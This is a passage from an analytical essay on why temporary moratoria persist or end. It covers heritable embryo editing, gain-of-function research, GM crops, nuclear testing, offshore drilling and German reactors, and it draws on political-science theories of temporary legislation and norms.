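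The House had already passed a bill for the whole of 2027 with the same restriction. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), lawyers who follow the FDA, suggested in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the provision might be "a step into more prohibitive constraints". It looks more like routine renewal, since the 2026 act contains the restriction under the same section number. A House summary, the Congressional Western Caucus' *FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies*, also describes the bill as "retaining" the restriction.

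If Congress let the rider lapse, heritable editing would still need approval from the FDA, which could again consider applications and could refuse them on safety grounds. During a shutdown, the agency would also have fewer staff to review applications. The main change would be that regulators would decide case by case, as they do for other experimental treatments.

### Pressure to allow it

Hunt reports that two teams published more precise work on editing human embryos in 2026, using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved, had thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a "non-starter", but now says the work restores the possibility of using it to treat disease. Scientists still expect significant obstacles before they can safely edit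 embryos meant for a pregnancy.

Investors have also become interested. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to prevent inherited disease by correcting embryos. Both described safety research as the first step, but a company that has raised money for this purpose has a reason to seek a change in the law. Until recently hardly anyone had a commercial stake in heritable editing, just as no company held a licence to mine Antarctica when governments banned mining there.

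Some ethicists now question the reasons for the ban. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods could make edits reversible, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversibility would weaken one of the strongest objections to heritable editing, that it imposes a lasting change on people who cannot consent. But the first child would still bear the risks of the original edit, and reversing it in later generations would require further interventions that also need to be safe.

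Other ethicists want firmer rules before the technology is ready. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross of the University of Rochester and Emily Packard Dawson call for enforceable international standards in the medical journal *JAMA*. Such standards would restrain companies and clinics for now, but could also give governments a basis for approving the first uses later.

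South Africa has come closest to lifting the restraint. Its 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing, which critics abroad read as the first explicit permission from any country. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns, and the national health research ethics council withdrew the section in 2025, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 opened a wider consultation on whether the country should ever allow the practice, and for what purposes.

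In 2015, after years of scientific reviews and public consultation, Britain's Parliament made an exception to its ban on heritable genetic changes, allowing clinics to replace faulty mitochondria in eggs or embryos. By 2025 doctors had reported eight births from the procedure. The children carry a small amount of DNA from a donor, which daughters can pass on. Editing nuclear DNA is still banned, but a future government that wanted to allow some of it could follow the same model.

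### Permanent, renewed or undecided

The answer depends on which restraint is in question, as their stated ends differ.

| Restraint | Stated end | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997) | None | The ban continues |
| British and Chinese bans | None | The bans continue |
| American rider (since December 2015) | The end of each funding period | It lapses, unless a stopgap carries it over |
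| 2019 proposal | About five years, then conditions | No international body adopted it |
| 2025 proposal | Ten years | No government is bound by it |
| South African guidelines | Under consultation since 2026 | The withdrawn section stays out |

Most countries that have a rule on heritable genome editing prohibit it, and their bans were open-ended from the start, so no temporary restraint became permanent there. Proposals for a moratorium came on top of these bans. If the ten years proposed in 2025 passed with no further call for a moratorium, a clinic in Britain or France would still be breaking the law by implanting an edited embryo.

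Congress adopted the American rider for one year but has renewed it for more than a decade, much as Israel's Knesset has repeatedly renewed its ban on cloning and heritable editing. Unlike the Oviedo ban, the rider needs new votes to stay in force, though being part of a larger budget bill helps protect it. Its survival is weak evidence of settled American opinion, since Congress has hardly ever voted on it separately.

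Scientists have not yet decided whether the restraint should be permanent. In 2015 they set two conditions for lifting it, safety and broad consensus, and neither has been met. Experiments can test safety, and the embryo work of 2026 may be an early step towards it. Broad consensus is much harder to recognise, because no one has said how many people must agree or who would declare that they do. Those who favour waiting could fairly cite this condition long after editing had become safe, since it has applied from the beginning.

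The closest parallel among the earlier cases is research cloning, where scientists wanted to do the work and persuaded several governments to allow it. If base editing became reliable, companies and the small number of couples without other options could make a similar case. In most countries they would have to persuade a legislature to change a law that has no expiry date.

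## Which other moratoria ended, and which did not?

People cite the restraints on whaling, Antarctic mining, cloning and embryo editing largely because they are still in force, so these examples cannot show how often moratoria last. Governments or scientists later dropped five of the eight halts below and extended the other three or made them permanent. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so that proportion is not a reliable estimate either. The cases are more useful for testing explanations of why some halts last, because in each of three fields (virus research, genetically modified crops and nuclear testing), one halt ended and a similar one did not.

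### Biologists who stopped and started again

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined DNA in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to put genes from an animal tumour virus into bacteria because the result might be dangerous. Two years later, other scientists were asking for the materials to do the same thing, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

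In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new drug resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other involved animal viruses. The halt was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The signatories admitted that they were judging possible dangers with little experimental evidence.

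The signatories had also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave everyone a date for deciding whether to restart the research. Without that date, an opponent could have argued for decades that some questions were still outstanding. Nobody could enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but researchers "universally observed" it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

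In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The halt lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or almost two years if it ended with the guidelines.

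The guidelines are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary bureaucracy for low-risk research. Asilomar therefore left a lasting restraint, which governs how scientists do the work without prohibiting it.

### Gain-of-function research, paused twice

Gain-of-function research makes a virus or other pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, two groups announced in 2012 that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and the outcry led to a year-long halt in such research.

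In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous to mammals or more easily spread through the air. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent research. Under the official text (U.S. Government, 2014), the pause would end when officials adopted a new policy, with six months planned for expert advice and three months for writing the policy.

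The pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. The advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and did not finish its recommendations until June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the health department turned the guidance into a review process in which a panel would examine the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day.

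Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, immediately said that his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have preferred to see the new reviews working before the pause ended. Researchers had to show that no safer method could answer their question, but the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubted that this requirement would stop many experiments. Some questions, such as whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, can only be answered by the dangerous experiment.

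The pause ended more than two years late, when its condition was met. The next pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", this time on any infectious agent or toxin. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said the suspension would last "at least until" officials completed a new policy, due within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that a Biden administration oversight policy had been due to take effect the next day. The order told officials to revise or replace that policy.

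The deadline passed in September 2025 with no new policy. Reason (2025) reported that critics of the research feared meaningful restrictions would never come. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay.

The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, with no end date. Agencies may fund research that only might have dangerous results, once an independent board has confirmed that it falls outside the ban. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban remains unless they change it.

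Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have issued it and set up the reviews. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) tells its researchers that even work whose results are only potentially dangerous remains paused for now. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less ready for new outbreaks.

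The suspension of the most dangerous experiments became a prohibition within fifteen months. The prohibition is weaker than the whaling limits or the Antarctic ban because a later president could withdraw it without a vote in Congress. It also covers only federally funded work, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require legislation.

The two pauses had different purposes. Officials in 2014 wanted to determine which studies should go forward and under what conditions. The 2025 order put its suspension under the heading "Stop Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research", so few people probably expected it to lead to general permission.

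### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing these products. Together they had enough votes to prevent the majority needed for approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to decide when governments deadlocked, but it chose not to push approvals through.

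The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export genetically modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. Ministers deadlocked that month over an insect-resistant sweetcorn, and in May the Commission approved it for import as food. The complaint probably mattered less than the new rules, because the Commission had proposed them two years before the complaint. But the complaint would have made further delay expensive. Some governments were still voting against approvals after the EU had met their stated condition.

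In November 2005, voters in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, approved a formal five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, to end on 27 November 2010. The government proposed three more years to "win time" for research, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). Parliament agreed, and has extended the ban whenever it was about to expire. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* counts the extension to 2025 as the fourth. In June 2025 parliament voted for a fifth, to the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The ban would then have lasted 25 years.

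Switzerland has usually extended its ban on growing genetically modified crops because the replacement rules were not ready. The government once proposed confining the crops to particular zones, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, but parliament rejected the zones and extended the ban. In 2022 parliament asked for a bill by mid-2024 that would approve newer breeding methods, such as gene editing, according to their risk. By October 2024 the government was promising the bill for early 2026, after the ban was due to expire, Swissinfo reported.

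Lawmakers therefore had to choose between extending the ban and having no suitable law. A parliamentary committee wanted two more years, but the government asked for five, and the lower house approved five by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The longer extension gave the government less reason to hurry.

The ban also covers new techniques. In 2021 the lower house refused by a large majority to exempt gene editing, according to VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium*. VLOG, a German association of companies that sell food made without genetic modification, welcomed the news as good for its whole industry.

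The EU moratorium blocked new products that American and Argentine farmers wanted to sell there. The Swiss ban covers only cultivation. It allows field trials and the sale of genetically modified food and animal feed, so foreign exporters have far less reason to fight it.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 and 1992

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The American and British governments had promised to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union also stopped testing, after two last tests in early November.

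When the year was over, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless Western countries did. From then on the pause had no stated end and depended only on each government's expectation that the others would not test. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the pause continued. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September, ending the pause after two years and ten months. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

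The American moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1992 and is now 34 years old. Congress passed a law that year banning American tests from October 1996, but the ban would lift if another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, and since then only presidential policy has kept the United States from testing.

One reason is that since 1993 the weapons laboratories have used computer models and smaller experiments to maintain confidence in the warheads without nuclear explosions, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. In May 2020 the press reported that officials had discussed a test, but the Trump administration and then the Biden administration reaffirmed the moratorium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

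The moratorium has been less secure since 30 October 2025, when President Trump said that resuming nuclear testing was appropriate because other countries were testing. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion were system tests with no nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). In December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether the policy had changed.

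The other nuclear powers' reactions recall 1961. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms-control experts, President Putin ordered his military to prepare options for testing, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States tested. China said it was keeping its own moratorium and denied American claims that it tested in secret.

On 30 September 2026 the American government set off a large chemical explosion under the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the country's warheads, said the aim was to get better at detecting nuclear tests in large underground chambers, which muffle the shock. It said China had carried out such a test in June 2020. Early in October, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, reported that Washington had still not said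 clearly whether explosive nuclear tests would resume.

Carrying out a decision to test would take at least 36 months, according to *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) by the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing. No country is known to have openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in September 2017, and in January 2026 the gap between tests became the longest since 1945, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (2026).

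### Offshore drilling and German reactors

In late 1981 the United States Congress used a budget rider to stop the government from leasing parts of the seabed off California to oil companies. Like the rider on embryo editing, it lasted one budget year at a time. Congress renewed it for more than 25 years and extended it to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. From 1990 a separate presidential order covered much of the same area.

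In July 2008 oil reached about 147 dollars a barrel, and American drivers were paying more than four dollars a gallon for petrol. President George W. Bush withdrew the presidential order that month and challenged Congress to drop the rider. Democratic leaders had defended it, but they faced an election in November and did not want to risk a government shutdown over drilling. They left it out of the stopgap budget, and it lapsed at the end of September. The budget process that had protected the rider for decades also let Congress drop it without a separate vote.

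After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had Germany's seven oldest working reactors shut down for three months of safety checks. On 30 June, the German parliament voted by a large majority to close those seven permanently, along with an eighth that was already idle, and to phase out the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.

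No other halt here became permanent so quickly, but the speed is less surprising because an earlier government had legislated a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had postponed it only in late 2010. The 2011 law largely restored the older policy. The coalition would probably not have abandoned its extension without the accident, so the three-month halt mainly gave it time to change course while the reactors were off.

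The energy company RWE sued over the three-month order, and the courts ruled it unlawful, but no reactor reopened as a result. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about 2.4 billion euros for losses caused by the phase-out.

### What separates the two groups

The table counts the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research separately because it ended differently from the first.

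| Restraint | Stated term or condition | Actual length | Who could lift it | What ended or prolonged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had evaluated the hazards | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the guidelines | The researchers | Safety rules |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy, expected within a year | 3 years 2 months | The US administration | A review process |
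| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days | Partly still in force | The US administration | A funding ban replaced part of it |
| EU crop approvals, 1998 | Until the EU had labelling and tracing rules | About 5½ years | The Commission, if governments deadlocked | New rules and a trade complaint |
| US offshore leasing, 1981 | One budget year | Nearly 27 years | Either house of Congress, by refusing to renew | High oil prices |
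| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, later no fixed end | 2 years 10 months | Any of the three governments | The Soviet Union resumed |
| Swiss crop growing, 2005 | Five years | Still in force, now to 2030 | Parliament, by not extending it | Five extensions |
| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | Under 5 months, then permanent closure | It would have lapsed | A phase-out law |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | At least nine months, then until a treaty took effect | Still in force after 34 years | The president | No pressing need to test |

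When people had said they were waiting for a workable rule to replace a halt, getting one did the most to end it, as with recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research in 2017 and European crop approvals. In Switzerland, the lack of such a rule has been the main argument for each extension, and several American states have barred new nuclear plants for decades while waiting for a way to dispose of the waste. But finished rules did not end the halts on whaling or Antarctic mining, although whaling governments had a method for setting safe catches and the Antarctic Treaty governments had a complete mining convention. Rules for drilling and for running reactors already existed when the American and German halts began, so a lack of rules cannot explain the outcome in either case.

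Stockpile stewardship had the opposite effect. It is an alternative to nuclear testing, so fewer people have a strong reason to lift the moratorium. Donated eggs and sperm may similarly reduce the number of people with a strong reason to lift the cloning bans.

The presence of organised users is a weaker explanation for why some moratoria ended. The molecular biologists of 1974 were unusually well placed, since they had imposed the pause on themselves and then worked out the precautions that ended it. Virologists also made their case heard during the long review that followed the 2014 pause, but their success in 2017 did not protect them in 2025, when an administration more suspicious of their work took office. Oil companies were rich and well organised throughout the drilling ban, yet it ended only after an oil price shock angered ordinary drivers. German power companies were no weaker,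 but they lost their reactors and received compensation.

Narrow scope does not distinguish the moratoria that ended from those that lasted. The two pauses in biology that ended were narrow, but so was the German halt, which covered seven working reactors and led to the closure of all seventeen. The Swiss ban may have lasted because it is narrow, since it does not apply to shoppers, importers or researchers. The 1958 pause, the broadest of the five that ended, covered every nuclear test by three countries and lasted less than three years.

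The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing ended one halt outright, in 1961. The American moratorium that began in 1992 continued even though France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested after that. The 1961 test came from the main adversary of the United States, when both countries were still developing new kinds of warhead and had much to learn from testing. By 1992 the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, and the Soviet Union had just collapsed. A rival's resumption therefore matters most when the activity would change who is ahead, so an openly acknowledged Russian or Chinese test would put more pressure on the moratorium than the Indian and Pakistani tests did.

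The end of a halt did not always bring the activity back. European farmers still grow few genetically modified crops. The main one is a maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt took hold, and since 2015 more than half of the member governments have used a new right to forbid such crops on their territory. In the United States, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 led the Obama administration to shelve its plans for drilling in new offshore areas, and by the start of 2025 the government had still not sold a new lease off California or the Atlantic coast.

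## What keeps a temporary restraint in force?

Some halts end once governments have the rules they were waiting for, but others stay in force even then. Six causes might explain why a restraint outlasts the reason for it, and most fit some of the four main cases (whaling, Antarctic mining, human cloning and heritable genome editing) better than others. There may also be little to explain if few people wanted to do these things in the first place.

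### A minority can block repeal

When the first United States Congress debated a tariff law, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an expiry date the president or a single house could block its repeal. James Madison's proposal to add an expiry date won. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, recounts the debate and argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The difference matters because passing any law takes so much effort.

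Gersen distinguishes the effort of enacting a law from the effort of keeping it. Supporters of a permanent law have to pass it once and then only fend off attempts at repeal, which is almost certainly easier than passing something new. Supporters of a temporary law must win again each time it expires. Opponents have little reason to attack a three-year law in its second year, since they can wait for it to end.

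His analysis also suggests that a temporary law should be easier to pass than a permanent one. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to its supporters, and they value each year at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent law is then worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = *v*/(1 − δ), while a temporary law is worth only the sum of the first few terms. If δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10*v* and a five-year law about 4.1*v*.

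The same sum can measure what an industry loses when a law shuts it down. By this measure, the industry should fight a five-year halt less than half as hard as a permanent ban. But if the law calls for a review after five years instead of expiring, the industry may lose the full 10*v* after resisting as if it stood to lose only 4.1*v*. A whaling government that expected catch limits above zero by 1990 would have made this mistake.

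Legislators sometimes make repeal difficult on purpose. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains that people who design institutions expect their rivals to hold power one day, so they write rules that are hard to reverse, even if this limits their own options. The unanimity rule in the April 1991 draft of the Antarctic mining ban would have made the ban hard to reverse.

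People may also favour an existing rule simply because it exists. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked students to imagine investing an inheritance. Some inherited cash, while others inherited a portfolio already invested largely in one of the available options. Both groups had the same options, and switching had no significant cost. Across the questions, students chose most options more often when the option was already in place.

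Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the effect in an equation. If a share *N* of people would choose an option on neutral terms, about 0.17 + 0.83*N* choose it when it is the status quo. If four options were equally popular, the existing one would get 38.5 percent and each of the others 20.5 percent. The advantage shrinks as *N* rises, so it helps unpopular options most.

Another of their questions more closely resembles a government's review of an old rule. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, and learned how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average, and when it was 300,000 they gave it 200,000, so the old decision influenced the new one but did not determine it.

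These choices were hypothetical, and the students received no payment for them. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes two later experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants, in which the researchers registered their plans in advance. They found the bias in three of the four scenarios they repeated. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias weaker where preferences were stronger. It therefore probably has less effect on whaling delegates, who arrive with firm views and instructions from their governments, than on legislators with no strong opinion, like most of those who have voted on Israel's cloning ban.

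Whaling is the best evidence that a minority can keep a restraint in place. In 2006 a bare majority called the moratorium unnecessary, but ending it would have taken three-quarters of the votes. Israel's cloning ban and the Swiss ban on growing genetically modified crops are evidence against the blocking-minority explanation, because both have expiry dates and each country's parliament has renewed its ban five times.

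*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a way to reconcile these cases. It models the renewal of temporary laws and concludes that renewal depends on whether the legislators who can block it would accept the permanent law that would otherwise apply. If Israel's ban lapsed, no law would specifically prohibit cloning a person, an outcome almost nobody in the Knesset wanted. By contrast, the ten-year ban on certain assault weapons that the United States passed in 1994 lapsed on schedule despite proposals to make it permanent, presumably because enough legislators could accept the older law.

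### Conditions that can grow

A company can tell from its sales that a product is bad, but Pierson points out that politics has no comparable measure. Politicians pursue several goals at once, and it is hard to observe how well a policy works or which part of it has failed. A government that would rather keep a restraint can therefore usually find something that still needs attention.

The whaling negotiations are the clearest example of added conditions, because members kept lengthening the list of matters to settle. But people may add conditions because they have learned something. Gersen argues that one advantage of temporary laws is that legislators can later use information they lacked the first time. A new condition is more likely to be a pretext if it is unrelated to the original reason for the halt. By that standard, animal welfare was the most doubtful addition to the whaling talks.

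Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops is evidence against this explanation. Some governments still voted against approvals after the EU had met their conditions, but the European Commission used its power to break the deadlock. New conditions therefore prolong a restraint only if the people who add them can also block its end. Opponents of whaling could both add conditions and block an end to the moratorium.

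Opponents of heritable editing may not need new conditions to keep the restraint in force, because it is already hard to tell whether the broad consensus that scientists asked for in 2015 has been reached.

### The industry that would ask for repeal

Pierson illustrates how an early lead can become permanent with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next is two-thirds, and after a second red it rises to three-quarters. The proportions settle after many draws, but nobody can predict where at the start because the first few draws have so much influence. Economists call such processes increasing returns.

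Industries can grow in a similar way. Companies invest in equipment, workers learn specialised skills, and towns come to depend on the jobs, so each step makes the next more attractive. A halt before the first investment prevents this from starting. An industry also needs to organise before it can campaign for repeal. Repeal would benefit every company, including those that did nothing to win it, so each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Established industries overcome this problem through trade associations, but an industry halted before it started has no companies to do the lobbying.

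A temporary restraint may be easier to keep in force when no industry has existing operations to protect. Antarctic mining fits this well, because no company had a mine or a licence there in 1991. Whaling fits in part, because the big fleets disappeared but Norway, Iceland and Japan kept small hunts under their exemptions.

The German nuclear shutdown does not fit Pierson's argument well. Seventeen reactors were in service, with the investment and expertise that Pierson sees as a source of resistance, yet the power companies won only compensation. A restraint also does not always prevent an industry from forming. Investors are already funding companies that hope to edit embryos, although no country expressly permits the use of edited embryos for a pregnancy. These companies could use laboratories and clinics that already existed for other purposes, whereas a mining company in Antarctica would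 have had to start almost from nothing.

Pierson also accepts that governments can sometimes change course by decree when switching takes little money or effort. His example is Britain's change to metric units, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once. Lifting a ban may likewise take governments little money or effort, since legislators only have to repeal it and investors pay for the rest. The lack of an industry leaves a ban without organised opponents, but it does not make the ban hard to lift if demand appears suddenly.

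### From uncertainty to principle

A restraint adopted because too little is known about an activity should end once enough is known. If its supporters come to think the activity is wrong in itself, better knowledge no longer gives them a reason to lift it.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how such convictions spread among governments. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, and divide its life into three stages:

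1. Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm.
2. Once enough governments have adopted it, others follow quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to be accepted and respected.
3. The norm becomes so familiar that people stop debating it, as few now ask whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely begins to spread rapidly before a third of the world's states have accepted it. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Sixty states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why the change comes at that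 point.

A restraint that reached the third stage would be very secure, because no one would think of proposing its repeal, even at a scheduled review. Whaling is the best example of a change in reasons, since governments cited uncertain science in 1982 and many of them later opposed whaling outright. But the whaling moratorium has not reached the third stage, since members still argue about it at most meetings. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the excuses people make, such as the American government's explanations of why it still needed landmines in Korea. Japan's description of its hunts as research is similar evidence.

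The reason for restricting Antarctic mining changed in a similar way. Governments stopped it in the 1970s because they had no agreed rules, but in 1989 the French and Australian leaders rejected it as incompatible with protecting the continent.

A temporary restraint can last without its justification shifting from practical concerns to principle, and that shift does not always happen. The cloning bans did not need new reasons because the Council of Europe cited human dignity from the beginning, while others worried about safety. The American moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted 34 years mainly because the weapons laboratories do not need the tests. Scientists became less worried about recombinant DNA as they gained experience.

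Finnemore and Sikkink also review the claim that norms are most likely to spread when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the harm follows directly from the act. Cloning fits because the child would suffer the defects, but Antarctic mining does not, since it would injure no obvious group of victims. Heritable editing is a harder case. Seventy-five countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That is more than a third of the world's states, which puts the norm past the threshold, yet South Africa briefly seemed to allow the practice and several ethicists still question the ban.

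A temporary rule might also change people's habits. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can keep influencing people after they expire, because some of the behaviour they affect does not depend on enforcement. Habit may help explain why nobody is known to have tried cloning in Israel when its ban lapsed, but the technique also worked too poorly to tempt anyone.

### Lost evidence and lost skills

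A restraint can also prevent people from learning whether it is still necessary. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the history of nuclear weapons programmes and designers' recollections to study knowledge that specialists gain by practice and cannot fully write down. They concluded that if weapons design stopped and designers did not pass their knowledge on to a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, because anyone who returned to the work would have to rediscover part of it. They thought even a test ban could cause some of this loss.

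Any loss of skills during a halt would mainly make it harder to restart, which would in turn be a reason to keep the restraint. The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States would need at least 36 months to carry out a decision to resume nuclear testing, which suggests that some capacity has been lost. But the American government also paid its laboratories to preserve their expertise by other means, so skills do not have to disappear during a halt.

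Some of the evidence needed to decide whether to lift a restraint can come only from doing what it forbids, as with the experiments on how bird flu spreads between ferrets. Heritable editing has a similar problem. Laboratory work can show how accurate an edit is, but only births can show whether edited children grow up healthy. In the United States, a budget rider prevents regulators from even considering a trial.

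So far, though, people have usually found other ways to get the evidence they wanted. The American government ended its first pause on gain-of-function research after a written assessment of the risks, without the forbidden experiments. Laboratory work on embryos has made editing more precise while the clinical bans have stayed in place, and experiments on monkeys continue to show how dangerous cloning is. The clearest example is whaling, where biologists developed their method for setting safe catches while the moratorium was in force.

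Restraints may also discourage people from entering a field. Pierson observes that people invest in the skills that existing policies reward. This makes the Israeli scientists' fears about a permanent cloning ban plausible, though Israel never tested them.

### Organisations with a restraint to defend

People who campaign for a norm usually need an organisation, and the organisation often outlasts the campaign. The International Committee of the Red Cross helped to bring about the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and the wounded in war. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how it afterwards helped states teach the rules to their soldiers, collected information about violations and published it to press offenders to comply.

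Starting an organisation is harder than keeping one going. Pierson cites a count by the sociologist Theda Skocpol of the American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that share for groups open to only one sex. She found 58, of which 26 were still above that threshold at the time of her count. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above it for at least fifty years. She counted only groups that had become very large, so the figures may exaggerate how long an ordinary campaign group lasts.

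Campaigners celebrated when the whaling talks collapsed in 2010, although the proposed deal might have reduced the number of whales killed. Campaigners were not the only obstacle to the deal, but a group that has promised its members that it will defend a ban may find such a compromise hard to accept.

Businesses can also come to defend a temporary ban. The German companies that welcomed Switzerland's extension of its crop ban would have a commercial reason to support such bans even if everyone agreed that the crops were safe.

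Organised campaigning does not guarantee success. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also built a powerful temperance movement, but it never won over enough countries for abstinence from alcohol to become an international norm. A restraint can also last without organised defenders. Israel's cloning ban has survived although hardly anyone attends the hearings about it.

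### Perhaps these restraints need no special explanation

Whale meat had a small market, Antarctic minerals were not worth extracting, and cloning a person was dangerous and of little use to anyone. The restraints may have lasted because people gave up almost nothing by keeping them, or because the judgement behind them was right. If so, the result would have been much the same without the voting rules and campaign groups.

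Pierson warns against assuming that an institution exists because it serves a useful purpose. Many outcomes may have been possible at the start, and the one that happened may have lasted because people adapted to it. This is a good reason to look for other explanations, but it does not rule out usefulness as the explanation in any particular case.

Repeated renewal is weak evidence that a restraint is sound, especially if hardly anyone attends the review. From 1976, about half of the American states passed laws that closed agencies or ended regulations unless legislators renewed them after a review. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who found that these laws had abolished only trivial rules, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. The other rules may have deserved to survive, or the reviews may have been too superficial to catch the bad ones. Kysar (2011) doubts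 that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information.

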